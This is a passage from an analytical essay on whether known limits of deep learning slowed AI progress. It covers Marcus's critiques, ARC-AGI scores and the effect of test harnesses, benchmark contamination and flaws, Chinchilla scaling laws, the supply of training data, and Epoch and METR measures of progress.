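Marcus repeated his case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that larger models were becoming more fluent but no more trustworthy. He and Davis had prompted GPT-3 with a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

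OpenAI released ChatGPT less than nine months later and GPT-4 within about a year. The newer models could usually handle stories like the one about the juice. But Marcus had not said that progress would stop altogether, and his complaint that the models made things up remained valid.

He was right about radiologists. In 2016 Hinton had said that people should stop training them, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, and American training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Software has improved at analysing images, but that is only part of a radiologist's job, just as diagnosis was only part of a doctor's job in the days of expert systems.

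Marcus also described a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A program based on hand-written rules scored three times as much as the best deep-learning entry. He took this as evidence for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs. He also cited arithmetic, where GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. Chatbots now often handle a long calculation by writing a short program and running it.

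In July 2025 Marcus wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated hybrid AI, because they did much better on some tests when they could run code. This is his main argument that he was right. Code is symbolic, but Marcus had expected researchers to need new ways of building symbols into the networks. These companies instead gave a neural network an ordinary programming tool and trained it to write the programs.

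The International Mathematical Olympiad is a more awkward comparison for him. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard, with 28 points out of 42, using systems that wrote proofs in a formal language and relied on a symbolic program to check them. People first had to translate the problems into that language. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, the gold-medal standard, using language models that worked in ordinary English without the symbolic checker.

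### Bets on the limits

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought larger models would fix most of the mistakes that Marcus collected. In June 2022 he bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an image model would get three of five detailed scenes right, with ten attempts at each. One scene was a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Image generators in 2022 often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement.

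After three months, Alexander claimed that a Google model had won him the bet, but he withdrew the claim when readers disputed his judging. In July 2025 he announced that OpenAI's GPT-4o had won it before the deadline. Size was probably not the whole explanation, despite the title of his original post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. DALL-E 2, released in 2022, worked from a summary of the caption that poorly recorded which property belonged to which object. In GPT-4o, the language model itself generates the picture piece by piece, with the full request available throughout. The pessimists were wrong about the timing, but they had a point that the method needed to change.

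In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach human-level general intelligence by 2029, but Musk did not accept. At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus on ten tasks that include understanding a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Several of the tasks are much harder than anything on the 2018 list, so Marcus could win even if AI had overcome every limit on that list.

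### Counting papers about limits

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much researchers write about the limits of language models. It began with 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, taken from leading conferences, mostly in language processing, and from the preprint site arXiv. Filtering by 90 keywords left 64,110. A language model then rated each abstract from 0, for no mention of language models, to 5, for a paper entirely about their limits. The 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher counted as being about limits.

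To check the model's ratings, people rated 445 of the abstracts. The model agreed with them at 0.74, and they agreed with one another at 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the model was wrong, its rating was more often too high than too low.

Kostikova and colleagues report that work on limits grew more than 12-fold at the conferences and 28-fold on arXiv. They do not make clear whether these figures refer to the number of papers or their share of all papers. Language models' own share of papers rose more than fivefold at the conferences and nearly eightfold on arXiv. If the figures for work on limits are also shares, the proportion of language-model papers that dealt with limits rose about 2.4-fold at the conferences and 3.5-fold on arXiv. By early 2025 that proportion was over 30 per cent.

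Half of the 14,648 papers in this category scored 3, meaning they discussed one or two limits in moderate detail but were mainly about something else. Only 559 scored 5. A paper can qualify by describing a fault at some length and then proposing a fix, so some of the increase comes from attempts to remove limits.

The attention a limit gets is also a poor measure of how serious it is. Reasoning accounted for roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the arXiv papers on limits throughout the period, even though models got much better at it. Generalisation's share fell from about 35 to 20 per cent, but that does not mean researchers had solved it or lost interest. If the total number of papers on limits grew only tenfold, the number on generalisation still rose nearly sixfold. Security's share grew, and security was bound to matter more once millions of people were using the models.

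A change in publishing rules can have an even larger effect. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) found 16,067 sections in which researchers described the limitations of their own work, in papers from two leading language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2020 and 2025. EMNLP made the section compulsory in 2022 and ACL in 2023. Only about 200 to 260 of the sections date from before the requirement. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the new rule, 95 left the section out, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. Anyone who only counted these sections would mistake the rule change for a sudden increase in the field's problems.

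Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to sort the contents into categories, and people decided whether to accept any new category it suggested. Their starting list had 18 types of limitation and 7 types of other material that authors include, such as future work and the strengths of the method. These sections also cover the weaknesses of individual studies, which may have nothing to do with the limits of language models. The rule cannot have directly inflated Kostikova and colleagues' count, because they looked only at titles and abstracts, but it may have made authors more willing to mention weaknesses there too.

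Even allowing for all this, knowing the limits did not make researchers leave deep learning. Between 2022 and early 2025, they published more and more about the limits of language models, while language models took up a growing share of their work. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, at least for research activity. Marcus's fear that too many people would crowd into one approach has proved more accurate than the idea that a list of its faults would drive them out.

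## ARC-AGI, a benchmark built around a known weakness

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles that most people can solve but that he expected to be very hard for machine learning. Progress was slow for about five years. In December 2024 a language model trained to reason at length solved most of them, and models have since reached high scores on two harder editions much faster. By November 2026 the top scores on the first two editions were above 95 per cent. On the third, the top score was 81 or 100 per cent, depending on the software around the model.

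### Skill and intelligence

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a practised task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in rules. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to do anything else. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 5 million, the first is more intelligent by his definition.

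His test, now called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that every black area enclosed by green is yellow.

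A programmer could write that rule in a few lines, so the hard part is finding it from a handful of examples. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so factual knowledge helps little. The test isolates one weakness, which is difficulty learning an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. Marcus had made much the same complaint about deep learning a year earlier, but Chollet provided a way to measure the weakness.

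### Five slow years and a jump

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by brute force, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Its program combined simple operations, such as flipping or cropping a grid, and kept any combination that reproduced all the examples. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three steps but a trillion sequences of six. This is Lighthill's combinatorial explosion again, and it limited the method to puzzles with fairly simple rules. By early 2024 the best score was still only 33 per cent. Language models did even worse, with OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring about 5 per cent.

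In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million on offer. The best score in that year's contest was 55.5 per cent. Two ideas account for much of the improvement. One was to have a language model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and keep those that fitted the examples. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, used this method to score 42 per cent on a separate public leaderboard. It was still a search, but the model proposed likely programs instead of trying every combination.

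The other idea was test-time training, which a team called MindsAI had been developing for ARC since 2023. It adjusts a model's weights for each puzzle by training on that puzzle's examples. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each example, and swapping colours gives many more.

In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much computing power.

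The scores below show the main steps in all three editions. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same basic test software, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness.

| Edition | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, released version | 3.0% |
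| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

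ARC-AGI-1 is saturated, meaning top scores are so high that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Ten entries on ARC Prize's November 2026 results page have the same score, 98.5 per cent.

### What the second edition cost

The ARC Prize team designed ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, to resist brute-force search. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but the released version of o3 solved almost none.

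The 2025 contest limited computing power, and ARC Prize puts the winning entry's cost at $0.20 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored more than twice as high, at $15.72 per puzzle. That works out to about $0.83 per correct answer for the contest winner and $29 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The same survey found systems of similar accuracy whose costs differed more than a thousandfold. Chollet's definition is about efficiency, so by his standard a higher score is a smaller achievement if it also costs more.

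Most of the successful systems of 2025 repeatedly proposed a solution, checked it against the examples, and used the errors to propose a better one. Reasoning models do something similar within a single long answer.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, measures success by the number of actions a player needs the first time they play a game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

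A program's score for a level is the baseline number of actions divided by the number it took, squared, up to a cap. A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A model that solves levels very inefficiently therefore scores close to zero, and its score can rise sharply once it needs fewer actions. This makes the rise since March look more sudden than a simple count of solved levels would.

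The early models had problems besides slowness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that saw what one action did but didn't work out the general rule, or mistook the game for a different one they knew. Others beat a level without learning anything they could use on the next. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent.

The test changed slightly as scores rose. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent at a cost of more than $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around then, ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from one action to the next, so later scores are not strictly comparable with those from March.

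Notes matter a lot on the Standard harness because they are a model's main way to keep what it has worked out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation for each game. For example, the entry "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. Better note-taking probably explains part of Astra's lead over earlier models.

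Astra's run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Why the same model scored 99.9 per cent

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, OpenAI examined ARC Prize's harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and prompts during a test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

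OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning and having it summarise old messages instead of losing them (compaction). The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

Other harnesses helped much more. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 per cent for the same model on the same public games. Its harness had the model make a prediction with each batch of moves and check it against the result. In 22 of the 25 games, the model saved the rules it had inferred as a working program.

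Some of this help is hard to separate from inside knowledge of the test. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Kepler, with which Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on the public games. But Kepler's developer had built it using those same games, and had to discard an earlier perfect run because the games' source code had leaked into it.

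In response to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now also publishes scores from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which retains hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness. On the Provider Adapter, its best score was 99.9 per cent, and it still scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning effort set to "none". At its highest setting on the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Astra's low scores on the Standard harness were therefore mostly due to a lack of memory between actions, rather than an inability to learn the games. The harness made less difference for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79.3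 per cent on the Standard harness and 97.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter at the same "high" setting, according to Luo and colleagues.

News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW admitted to making this mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and gave 62.7 against 7.8 per cent as the fair comparison. The November results page could mislead readers in the same way, because it lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 without naming a harness. That model's best published score on the Standard harness is 70.3 per cent.

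### Did people train for the test?

One explanation for the rise is that Chollet's test led people to work on the weakness. The ARC Prize drew 1,455 teams in 2025, and the number of papers submitted for its prizes rose from 47 to 90. Some entries were built only for these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one, CompressARC, which learns from each puzzle without any previous training. It solved 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

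OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had used 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training puzzles to train the version of o3 that made the jump in 2024. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those puzzles for training. The version released in 2025 scored only 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting, but it was also a smaller model, so the drop does not show how much that training mattered.

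ARC Prize found another sign in 2025, when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents the grids as digits and does not mention colours, but the model's reasoning referred to the digits by the colours that ARC uses on screen, such as green for 3. This suggests that its training data included a lot of material about ARC.

The evidence is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions smaller gains on a private puzzle test, which would fit with developers having trained on this genre of game. But the difference between the two tests could have many causes, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

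The rival explanation is that general progress removed the weakness. Reasoning models are useful for mathematics and programming as well as for coloured grids. OpenAI used retained reasoning and compaction in its ordinary products before applying them to ARC-AGI-3. Several companies also reached high scores within months of each other, which would be less likely if one of them had found a trick.

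But gains on one edition have not fully carried over to the next, as they should have if general progress had removed the weakness altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a similar gap in September, with 72.9 and 3.3 per cent. Part of the gap is by design, because ARC Prize builds each edition around things that current models cannot do, so a new edition will start with low scores however much models have improved.

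*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* raises the related objection that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most of the real world lacks.

I think general methods account for most of the rise in ARC-AGI scores, and training on similar puzzles probably added to it. Test-time training is the best example of an idea the benchmark encouraged, but reasoning models produced the largest jumps. Either explanation counts against the strong form of the claim that knowing a limit slows a field. Chollet described the weakness in 2019, and people who knew about it spent years trying to overcome it. The slow progress up to 2024 shows only that a published weakness can last when nobody has a good method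 for removing it.

### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Scores also rose on difficult benchmarks that did not test the learning of new rules. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, and the best score on it was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98 per cent.

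This fits the general-progress explanation, although developers also train specifically for mathematics. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, while Epoch withholds some to test for memorisation. The two scores also come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43.

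Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts in many subjects. The best models scored below 10 per cent when the exam came out in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 per cent that November. Some of the remaining errors were in the exam's own answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers it checked.

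### Flawed tasks and leaked answers

Flawed tasks can make progress seem to stop early, while leaked answers make models look better than they are. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Ten reject every correct solution, and ten have answers the models have already seen. A model that can solve none of the other 80 still scores 10 per cent, and one that can solve all of them scores only 90. Once models reach 90 per cent, scores stop rising, which looks like a limit of machine learning.

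Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. Top scores rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before OpenAI published an audit in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark.

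A model that wrote good fixes for everything could therefore have scored only in the low or mid 80s. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a score far above that range could mean that a model was remembering the original fixes, including details missing from the task description. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

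ARC Prize protects ARC-AGI-3 by keeping most of its games secret. Only 25 of the 135 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because the companies' servers have to process them during the test.

Having no common benchmark can be worse. In 2020 Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which means deleting weights from a neural network to make it smaller and faster while losing as little accuracy as possible. They found no clear evidence that pruning methods had improved over ten years. The papers used 49 data sets and 132 network designs between them, and more than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier one. The methods may well have improved, but no one could tell from the published results.

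## Scaling, diminishing returns and the supply of data

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a formula for how much a language model improves as it gets larger and trains on more text. By that formula, each halving of a model's avoidable error takes dozens of times as much computing power as the one before. Companies knew this and still spent far more. Progress in the most advanced models sped up in 2024 and, by the public measures, had not slowed by September 2026, though the gains kept getting more expensive.

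### The price of halving the error

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They recorded each model's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.94 means that p was typically about 14 per cent. For a model with N weights and D tokens of training text, the loss came out close to

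L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term estimates the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. Halving the second term requires multiplying N by 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, and halving the third requires multiplying D by 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes about 91 times as much.

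In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked these constants by recovering 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published graph, and got a noticeably different formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
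| Increase in model size that halves its term | 7.7-fold | 7.3-fold |
| Increase in text that halves its term | 11.9-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Increase in computing power that halves both | 91-fold | 49-fold |

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the refit, halving its avoidable loss would take about 510 billion weights, 9.3 trillion tokens and 49 times the computing power, and would lower its total loss by only 4 per cent. The next halving would take another 49-fold increase in computing power.

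The 1.82 is a much weaker kind of limit for language models than a Shannon limit, though the two look a little alike. It comes from fitting a curve, and the two fits of the same experiments give values 0.12 apart, a large gap compared with Chinchilla's total avoidable loss of about 0.16. It also applies only to predicting ordinary text, so a program that predicts web pages no better than this could still get much better at proving theorems.

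Diminishing returns were already known before 2022. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published a similar law in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that under their law, halving the total loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

Knowing the scaling law helped developers make better use of their computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the computing power train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. Most large models of the time had been trained on around 300 billion tokens whatever their size, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights. By the refit formula, Gopher's avoidable loss consisted of 0.13 from too little text and 0.05 from too small a model. Chinchilla,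 a model with a quarter of Gopher's weights, was trained on more than four times as much text with about the same computing power, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The resulting rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens for every weight. This ratio stays roughly constant as budgets grow because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the two exponents are nearly equal. But the rule minimises only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run for years afterwards. Meta trained the smallest of its first Llama 3 models on almost 100 times the recommended amount.

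### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Chinchilla's loss was only 3.5 per cent lower than Gopher's on a collection of web pages. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.5 per cent right, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

A large gain in ability can produce only a small fall in loss, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or purely a matter of chance. Suppose one token in 100 requires working something out, such as the answer to a sum, and a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 10 to 90 per cent. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.11, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.022, or about 1 per cent.

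Small improvements also add up over long tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Cutting the error rate per step from 1 to 0.5 per cent doubles the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing, from 69 to 138. A customer who pays for finished jobs may find this improvement worth a large increase in computing power.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Scaling laws predict the average loss across tokens quite well, but not which tokens will improve.

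### The stock of text

The same formula shows why text might run out. Three successive halvings of Chinchilla's data term would take about 410 trillion tokens.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 version of their paper, *Will we run out of data?*, they were less pessimistic, because well-filtered web pages had turned out to be good training data and models could benefit from training on the same text several times. Allowing for both, they put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, and Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* gives the same dates.

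A rough calculation gives the same period. According to Longterm Wiki, the computing power used for training grew 4.4-fold a year up to 2024. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text should grow with the square root of computing power, or 2.1-fold a year. A developer starting from the 15 trillion tokens Meta used in 2024 would therefore need 300 trillion by about 2028. Training small models on more text than the rule calls for brings the date forward.

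Most leading companies no longer publish how much text they use, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to running out. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the estimated stock. The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no sign that a shortage of data would hold the company up over the following 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

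The first deadline passed without an obvious effect on performance, and the second has only just begun. Developers had several ways to stretch the supply, including training on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, after which the benefit faded. Developers can also have models write training text, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts. That works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The stock of human text limits one way of training models, and it is probably still a serious limit for skills that nobody knows how to score automatically.

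### The plateau of 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that pre-training was yielding smaller gains than expected. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who co-invented AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

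The following month he told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He compared data to fossil fuel, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to the November reports by saying "there is no wall".

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was better than the company's previous general model, GPT-4o, but OpenAI charged 30 times as much to process a user's input. By then the company had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Its o1 reasoning models used more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

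OpenAI had released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, two months before the reports of a plateau. Developers who saw the returns to pre-training falling had therefore been working on an alternative before the public heard about the problem. Investment also continued after the reports. Four of the largest American technology companies spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

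### Epoch's index

Individual benchmarks are a poor guide to whether progress slowed, because the old ones become saturated and the new ones start near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines them. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, using a statistical model that gives every AI system an ability and every benchmark a difficulty. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−s(ability − difficulty))),

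where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and s is 0.2, a system at 140 should score 50 per cent, one at 150 should score 88 per cent, and one at 160 should score 98 per cent. The last ten points of ability hardly show on this benchmark, but they will show on a harder one. Systems that never took the same tests can be compared through others that overlap with both.

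The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4.5 scored 137.2, well above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (129.8) but below o1 (142.3). The best models without reasoning training gained about 11 points in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, or 6 a year. Pre-training was still producing gains, but reasoning models were improving faster. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 the following August, the best score rose by almost 8 points in under eight months.

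Epoch AI's undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024. In its data, which start in December 2021, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before the acceleration and about 15 afterwards. A later Epoch AI page puts the rate at 14 points a year from September 2024 to the beginning of September 2026. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. These figures show neither a slowdown nor a second acceleration.

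The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence that it did so in April 2024. That date is five months before the first public reasoning model, which is supposed to explain the acceleration. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method looks for a single break, while a real acceleration might be gradual. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed an acceleration, and two separate straight lines usually predicted best. The estimates for models before 2023 are unreliable, and GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133, so the earlier rate of progress and the size of the acceleration are quite uncertain.

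### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original set combined 66 tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds with much longer ones, including some for which experts had eight hours. This range let METR put models released six years apart on one graph.

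| Model | Date | Epoch's index | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | At least 16 hours |
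| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January, used more long tasks than the previous version. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The 196-day figure is the same as in the previous version, but it reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models. In March METR corrected a modelling choice that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. Later estimates of the doubling time by other groups are closer to four months.

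The measure has since reached its upper limit. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few tasks of that length. In its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that it may measure new models late or not at all. The horizons therefore show rapid progress up to early 2026 but provide almost no evidence about the months since.

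Time horizons are also easy to misread. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks are well defined and usually easy to score, so the horizon does not mean that the model can replace an employee for a day. Under the simple assumption that steps fail independently, halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so the same progress can look like explosive growth in task length or a steady fall in errors.

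### What the gains cost

Progress looks less encouraging by Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued, these runs cost 5.8 times as much in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The index rose only 1.9 times as fast in the second period, so each dollar of training would have bought about a third as much progress.

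This estimate is rough. It leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and nobody knows whether a point on the index at 160 represents the same improvement as a point at 120. But only a large error would reverse the conclusion that performance accelerated because spending grew faster than productivity fell.

Reaching a fixed standard has meanwhile become much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues used past prices to work out the cost of running benchmarks, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 every year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms. A company can therefore spend more each year to have the best model while the price of matching last year's best falls sharply, as also happened with computer chips.

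Customers have so far paid a growing share of the cost of scaling. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. Investors accepted diminishing returns as long as each improvement, however expensive, brought in more customers. If revenue stopped growing this fast, the diminishing returns described by scaling laws would become a good reason to stop investing in scaling.

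### The case for slowing

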